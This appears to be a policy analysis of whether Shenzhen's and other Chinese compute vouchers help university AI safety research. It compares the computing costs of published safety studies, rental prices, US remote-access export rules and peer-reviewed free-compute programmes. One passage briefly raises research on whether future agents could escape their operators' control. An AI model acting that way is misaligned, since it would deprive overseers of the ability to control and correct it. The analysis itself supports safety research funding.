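Some evidence suggests that local industrial goals shape what gets funded. Shenzhen's science bureau chose 21 research topics for a 2025 programme with Singapore. Seven are about robots or their batteries, and no title mentions AI safety (深圳市科技创新局, *“深圳-新加坡联合研发资助项目”课题指南*). Beijing's science foundation says the city's joint research funds are meant to meet regional or industrial needs.

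In Shenzhen, training vouchers, industrial projects and general projects compete directly for money because they all draw on the same research fund. Projects also compete for researchers' time. If a professor with five students joins a robot project worth 10 million yuan, the team may have no time for an interpretability project worth 300,000 yuan.

Industry needs some safety research and can pay for it. Robot makers have to keep people safe, and companies won't trust an agent with their data if hackers can take it over. Shenzhen's research programme covers both problems. Cutting its industrial topics wouldn't necessarily free money for other safety work, because a bureau whose job is to develop local industry would probably replace them with other industrial ones.

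Basic research also has its own funding. City money can follow national priorities too. When a university receives national money for an AI project it leads in a ministry's open competition, Shenzhen's industry bureau can match that money, up to 10 million yuan. Total government support can't exceed half the project's cost. If a ministry ran a competition on AI safety, Shenzhen could match the national funding without changing its own topic list.

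The crowding-out argument is weak for robot safety, which is on Shenzhen's list and which companies need, but it is stronger for interpretability. A research group can win a small grant to study whatever it likes, but a large experiment usually needs a company or an institute that shares the group's interests.

The argument is strongest for dangers that don't yet affect a product. Shenzhen's science bureau wants researchers to develop agents that learn and improve on their own. It also asks for protection for agents in cybersecurity, data management and privacy. A company selling such an agent has an obvious reason to keep hackers out, but less reason to pay for research on whether a future version could escape its operators' control.

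## Would more vouchers help university safety research?

More vouchers on current terms would probably help few safety groups. Most published safety experiments cost far less than the 500,000 yuan a year that Shenzhen requires applicants to spend. Many also consist largely of running models, which Shenzhen's voucher mostly excludes. Vouchers could matter more to groups that want to train or study large models. Nobody knows how many such groups exist, because researchers don't publish experiments they couldn't afford to run.

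### What safety experiments cost

Many AI papers now report how much computing the work took, and a new Chinese price index lets readers convert those figures into yuan. The index stood at 16.535 yuan per card-hour on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). The index expresses rental prices for different cards in Nvidia H100 equivalents. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 at FP16.

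Some safety research needs only one card. Training a model to reason can make it less safe, and *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) tests a way to prevent that. Its diagnostic work took about six card-hours for the smaller of two models, and each safety test took less than one. At the index price, six card-hours cost about 100 yuan.

Fine-tuning for alignment usually takes more card-hours. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 153 in total. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), run on a university cluster in New Jersey, needed up to 240 for one full cycle of training a model to avoid harmful answers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used about 4,200 for experiments added after review, although a typical run took about six.

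Interpretability and testing fall in between. *SAFER* (2025) looks inside reward models, which score another model's answers during training, for features that affect how they score safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents that operate a computer detect dangers in long tasks. *No Safe Dose* (2026), the most expensive example here, trained image generators from scratch 21 times to study how unsafe pictures in the training data affect their output.

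| Study | Main work | Card-hours | Cost at the H100 index price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* | Fine-tuning | 153 | About 2,500 yuan |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Fine-tuning, one cycle | Up to 240 | About 4,000 yuan |
| *SAFER* | Interpretability and reward model training | 435 | About 7,200 yuan |
| *LPS-Bench* | Testing | 672 | About 11,100 yuan, plus 5,000 in model fees |
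| *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* | Fine-tuning and testing, added experiments only | 4,200 | About 69,000 yuan |
| *No Safe Dose* | Training from scratch | 6,300 | About 104,000 yuan |

These costs are rough, and most are too high because most of the studies used cheaper cards than the H100. Hangzhou Dianzi University charges outsiders 6 yuan for an A100. At that rate, *Margin Dynamics* would have cost 918 yuan, less than the 1,000-yuan allowance that Tsinghua gives each student.

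The table understates the cost of *No Safe Dose*, which used Nvidia's newer GB200 chips for 2,900 of its hours. A related chip, the B200, recently rented for $9.43 an hour on the international market, according to Eastmoney's *GPU租赁价走高！算力租赁概念密集涨停* (2026). If the GB200s rented for the same price, the whole study would cost about 250,000 yuan at 7 yuan to the dollar, which is still only half of Shenzhen's minimum.

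Published totals can also leave out failed runs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) trained on two H100s, sometimes with a third for testing, and acknowledges that the full project used more computing than the runs it reports. *ThinkSafe* (2026), on making reasoning models safer, also used two H100s. A group that kept three H100s busy all year would spend about 435,000 yuan, too little to apply in Shenzhen without help from other laboratories at its university.

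### What a voucher would cover

If a project like *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* met the minimum spend, Shenzhen's voucher might cover all three cards, including the one used to test the group's half-trained models.

*No Safe Dose* is harder to classify. Training used about 3,600 of its 6,300 card-hours, or 57%. Much of the rest was used to run other developers' classifiers over millions of training images to label the unsafe ones. The study needed this labeling, but Shenzhen might not count it as training.

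*SAFER* used about 15 card-hours for interpretability work, including training the small models that pick out features. The other 420 were used to train reward models, including baselines. A voucher that excluded interpretability would therefore still cover most of this project's computing, but it would cover much less of the computing for a study that only examined existing models.

*LPS-Bench* involved no training, so it would get nothing, even for its 5,000 yuan in model fees. Wenzhou's model voucher might refund up to 1,500 yuan of those fees, but few researchers would fill in the forms for that amount.

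### Is money what holds groups back?

These budgets indicate what groups could afford, which may be much less than they wanted. *SAFER* attributes its use of fairly small models to limited computing and acknowledges that its method still needs testing on larger ones. The team used Nvidia's RTX 4090D, a card made for the Chinese market, so it was probably working in China.

With a model ten times larger and the same data, *SAFER* would need roughly ten times as much computation, or about 4,350 H100-hours at most, which would cost about 72,000 yuan. A Shenzhen general project grant of 300,000 yuan could cover that, but the group would also need to use several GPUs at the same time, with fast connections between them. A laboratory with a few gaming GPUs can't get the same result by running them for longer if the model doesn't fit in their memory.

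The link between computing and research output is weaker than it might seem. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing tended to have more citations. But strong groups attract both citations and chips, so this doesn't show what would happen if a city gave a weak group more chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers papers from leading language-processing conferences, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer.

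Access to models can be a bigger problem than the price of chips. The *LPS-Bench* team, which reports its fees in yuan and so is probably Chinese too, could use DeepSeek's models through the company's own service, but reached the GPT, Gemini and Claude models through third-party resellers and could not verify which versions it was testing. Another team might get different results and not know why. Official access for researchers would fix this, but a bigger voucher wouldn't.

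Vouchers don't pay for staff either, and a group with one doctoral student can run only so many experiments, however cheap the chips are. A survey asking Chinese safety groups to choose between computing, another researcher and reliable access to closed models would be a better guide to their needs than their published budgets, but no one has run one. For now, the evidence suggests that a shortage of computing more often limits the size of the models these groups study than stops their work entirely.

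### Idle data centres and rising rents

One argument for vouchers is that they put underused data centres to work. Tom's Hardware reported that some centres were running at 20% to 30% of capacity after a building boom. If those chips suit research, a university can use them without taking them from anyone else, and the real cost of the extra experiments is little more than the electricity.

That argument was weaker by late 2026. The monthly rent for an H100 server around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to the finance site CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). If the server has the usual eight cards, the November rent is about 16.4 yuan per card-hour, almost the same as the Shanghai index.

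The price increase is large enough to cancel out the savings from some vouchers. A user with a 30% subsidy would pay 67,200 yuan for the server in November, more than the full price in June. A user with a 50% subsidy would pay 48,000 yuan.

Rents rose even though China was adding chips quickly. The country's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year (China Daily, *China bolsters construction of national computing network*, 2026). Beijing had 82 exaflops by mid-year and planned to exceed 130 by year-end (Deng, *China, long seen as the world's factory*, 2026). But an executive at Tencent's cloud business estimated that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Tencent rents out computing, so it benefits if customers expect a shortage, though the rise in rents also suggests that demand was outgrowing supply.

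The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers, which is some evidence that rents could fall. The article concerns the wider market for these chips, and American export controls limit how much of any surplus could reach China. Still, a university should be wary of signing a long contract on the assumption that rents can only rise.

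Both the empty data centres and the shortage can be real. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication told a conference in November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Zheng described three mismatches:

- Training needs large clusters, while running models needs many small groups of chips.
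- Data centres are busy at peak hours and idle at other times, but don't charge less when they are idle.
- Places with cheap power lack customers, and places with customers lack power.

Local vouchers do little about the last of these, since a university can't use a Shenzhen voucher to run experiments at an underused data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The second mismatch is more promising for academics. A chatbot company has to answer its users at once, but a researcher can often run an experiment overnight. A voucher that covers a larger share of the cost during off-peak hours could help laboratories and make better use of existing chips.

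Idle chips may also be a different make from the ones a researcher's code was written for. Moving a model between manufacturers' chips can require rewriting a lot of code, according to *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. That work is harder to justify for a doctoral student, who may need the code for only one paper, than for a company whose product has many users.

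### Who gains from a discount in a shortage?

If a subsidy covered every customer and data centres couldn't add chips, customers would bid up the rent and most of the money would end up with the data centres. Vouchers are too small to have much of this effect nationally. China's computing rental market is worth about 260 billion yuan in 2026, according to CFi.CN, and Shenzhen's annual pool of 500 million yuan is about 0.2% of that. The pool could have more effect on prices at the city's approved data centres.

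A university that wins a voucher therefore gets cheaper computing. But when every suitable chip is in use, it can get chips only if another user goes without. That may be worthwhile if the university is studying deception and the other user is a company making advertising images. If the city gives nearly all the vouchers to companies, though, the vouchers make it harder for a laboratory without one to find chips.

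### The American rule on remote computing

A new American rule is more likely to affect universities through the rent they pay for computing power than through their own contracts. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that until November 2026, US export controls stopped many advanced chips from going to China but didn't bar data centres in other countries from renting them to Chinese users. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, wants to stop users from getting round the controls this way.

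The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

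No study in the table comes close to the threshold. However, it appears to apply to all of a centre's Chinese customers together, so a foreign data centre near the limit might turn away a university that wants only two cards.

It is also unclear whether the rule covers universities. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies", as does the passage of the rule quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Wiley uses the broader word "entity". A public university isn't a company in the ordinary sense, but a cautious data centre operator may not want to risk serving one without a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

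The rule doesn't restrict the use of vouchers, which pay for computing inside China. But Chinese companies that lose access to chips abroad will compete with universities for chips at home. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already begun to limit Chinese customers' overseas rentals and that cards China could legally buy were running short.

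More chip imports could ease the pressure. The United States used to presume it would deny licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but since January 2026 it has reviewed applications case by case if the applicant meets certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026). Access to advanced chips remains the biggest cost problem for Chinese AI data centres, according to an analysis reported in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026).

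### Do vouchers lead to extra research?

A voucher adds to research only if the user does something it wouldn't have done anyway. For a compute voucher, the extra computing bought by each yuan of subsidy is

(rent with the voucher − rent without it) ÷ (subsidy rate × rent with the voucher).

Suppose a voucher covers 50% of a laboratory's computing bill. If a laboratory that would have rented nothing now spends 100,000 yuan, the city pays 50,000, and each yuan of subsidy produces two yuan of extra computing. If the laboratory would have spent 80,000 yuan anyway, each yuan of subsidy produces 0.4 yuan of extra computing. If it would have spent the full 100,000, the voucher produces no extra computing but frees 50,000 yuan for other things.

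The best evidence comes from innovation vouchers for small companies. In 2004 the Dutch government offered vouchers worth up to 7,500 euros for buying research from universities and other institutes. More companies applied than the government could fund, so it held a lottery. This let Maarten Cornet and colleagues compare winners with losers in a 2006 study. Of every ten vouchers, about eight paid for projects that wouldn't otherwise have gone ahead, one paid for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, and one went unused.

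A British trial found that the benefits of vouchers can fade. The Creative Credits scheme in Manchester gave randomly chosen small companies £4,000 towards a project with a designer, film-maker or other creative business, and the companies added at least £1,000. Hasan Bakhshi and colleagues found in 2015 that recipients were more innovative and had faster sales growth after six months, but the differences were no longer statistically significant after a year.

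Both trials involved small sums and companies that rarely bought such services. A safety group that has never rented a large cluster is in a similar position, so a small voucher might well lead it to try an experiment it would otherwise have skipped. The trials are little help in predicting how a company that already spends 20 million yuan a year on chips would respond.

Another risk is that recipients relabel other spending as research. In a 2021 paper, Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a tax cut for Chinese companies whose research spending passed a threshold. Companies reported more research, but some had relabelled other expenses. The economists estimated that relabelling made up about 24% of reported research spending.

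Shenzhen's minimum spend creates a similar temptation. An applicant that spends 450,000 yuan on renting compute gets nothing, while one that spends 500,000 can get 250,000. A university just below the minimum has a strong reason to rent chips it doesn't need or to count ordinary computing as AI training. Usage logs make false claims harder, but reviewers can't tell from them whether an experiment was worth running.

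Shenzhen could measure the effect of its vouchers without much extra work. If it had more eligible small applicants than it could fund, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the research of winners and losers two years later. It could also compare applicants just above and just below the spending minimum, although some would have adjusted their spending to get over it.

### Free computing awarded by peer review

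The main alternative is to give academics free computing and let experts choose the projects. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers time on computers provided by government agencies and companies. Its first call was for work on safe and trustworthy AI, including testing, interpretability and resistance to attacks. The programme announced its first 35 projects that May.

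Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge. Academics apply for computing time, which is free. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, announced in 2025, combines grants of up to £1 million with cloud computing, so a group can get both money for staff and access to chips through one application.

This approach would remove several obstacles that Chinese safety groups face with vouchers. They wouldn't have to pay half the rent or spend a minimum amount, and reviewers could approve an interpretability study that involved no training. A government could also reserve computing time for safety research, which the voucher schemes don't do.

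Peer review takes time, however, and reviewers tend to trust researchers who already have good results. They may also share the official preference for useful products. Groups given free computing time have to use the machine they are assigned, while voucher holders can choose among approved data centres. Like vouchers, free computing time doesn't add to the supply of chips, so in a shortage the government still has to take them from other users or buy more.

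In the 2010s, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and Guangdong province ran a joint programme that supported research using Tianhe-2, the supercomputer at the national centre in Guangzhou. The programme was mainly for scientific computing, but it shows that a province can help pay for researchers' computing without requiring them to rent it first.

Newer Chinese platforms mainly connect computers rather than give away computing time. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology describes one in Shanghai that helps universities and research institutes find capacity for work such as drug screening and astrophysics. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory said that a real-time database already covered about 70% of the country's computing resources, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). But he expected sharing over the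 next five years to be mainly within and between companies. A network on which anyone can run a job without knowing where it is processed could take one or two decades.

A programme for safety groups could start sooner because it would be cheap. One applicant in Shenzhen can claim 10 million yuan a year, which would rent about 605,000 H100-hours at the November index price. Split evenly, that would give each of the 20 university groups in Concordia AI's national survey about 30,000 hours, enough to run three to four H100s all year and nearly five times what *No Safe Dose* used.

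A city would probably want such a programme to use Chinese chips. If so, it should set aside some of the money for engineers to adapt the research groups' software, or much of the free computing time could go unused.
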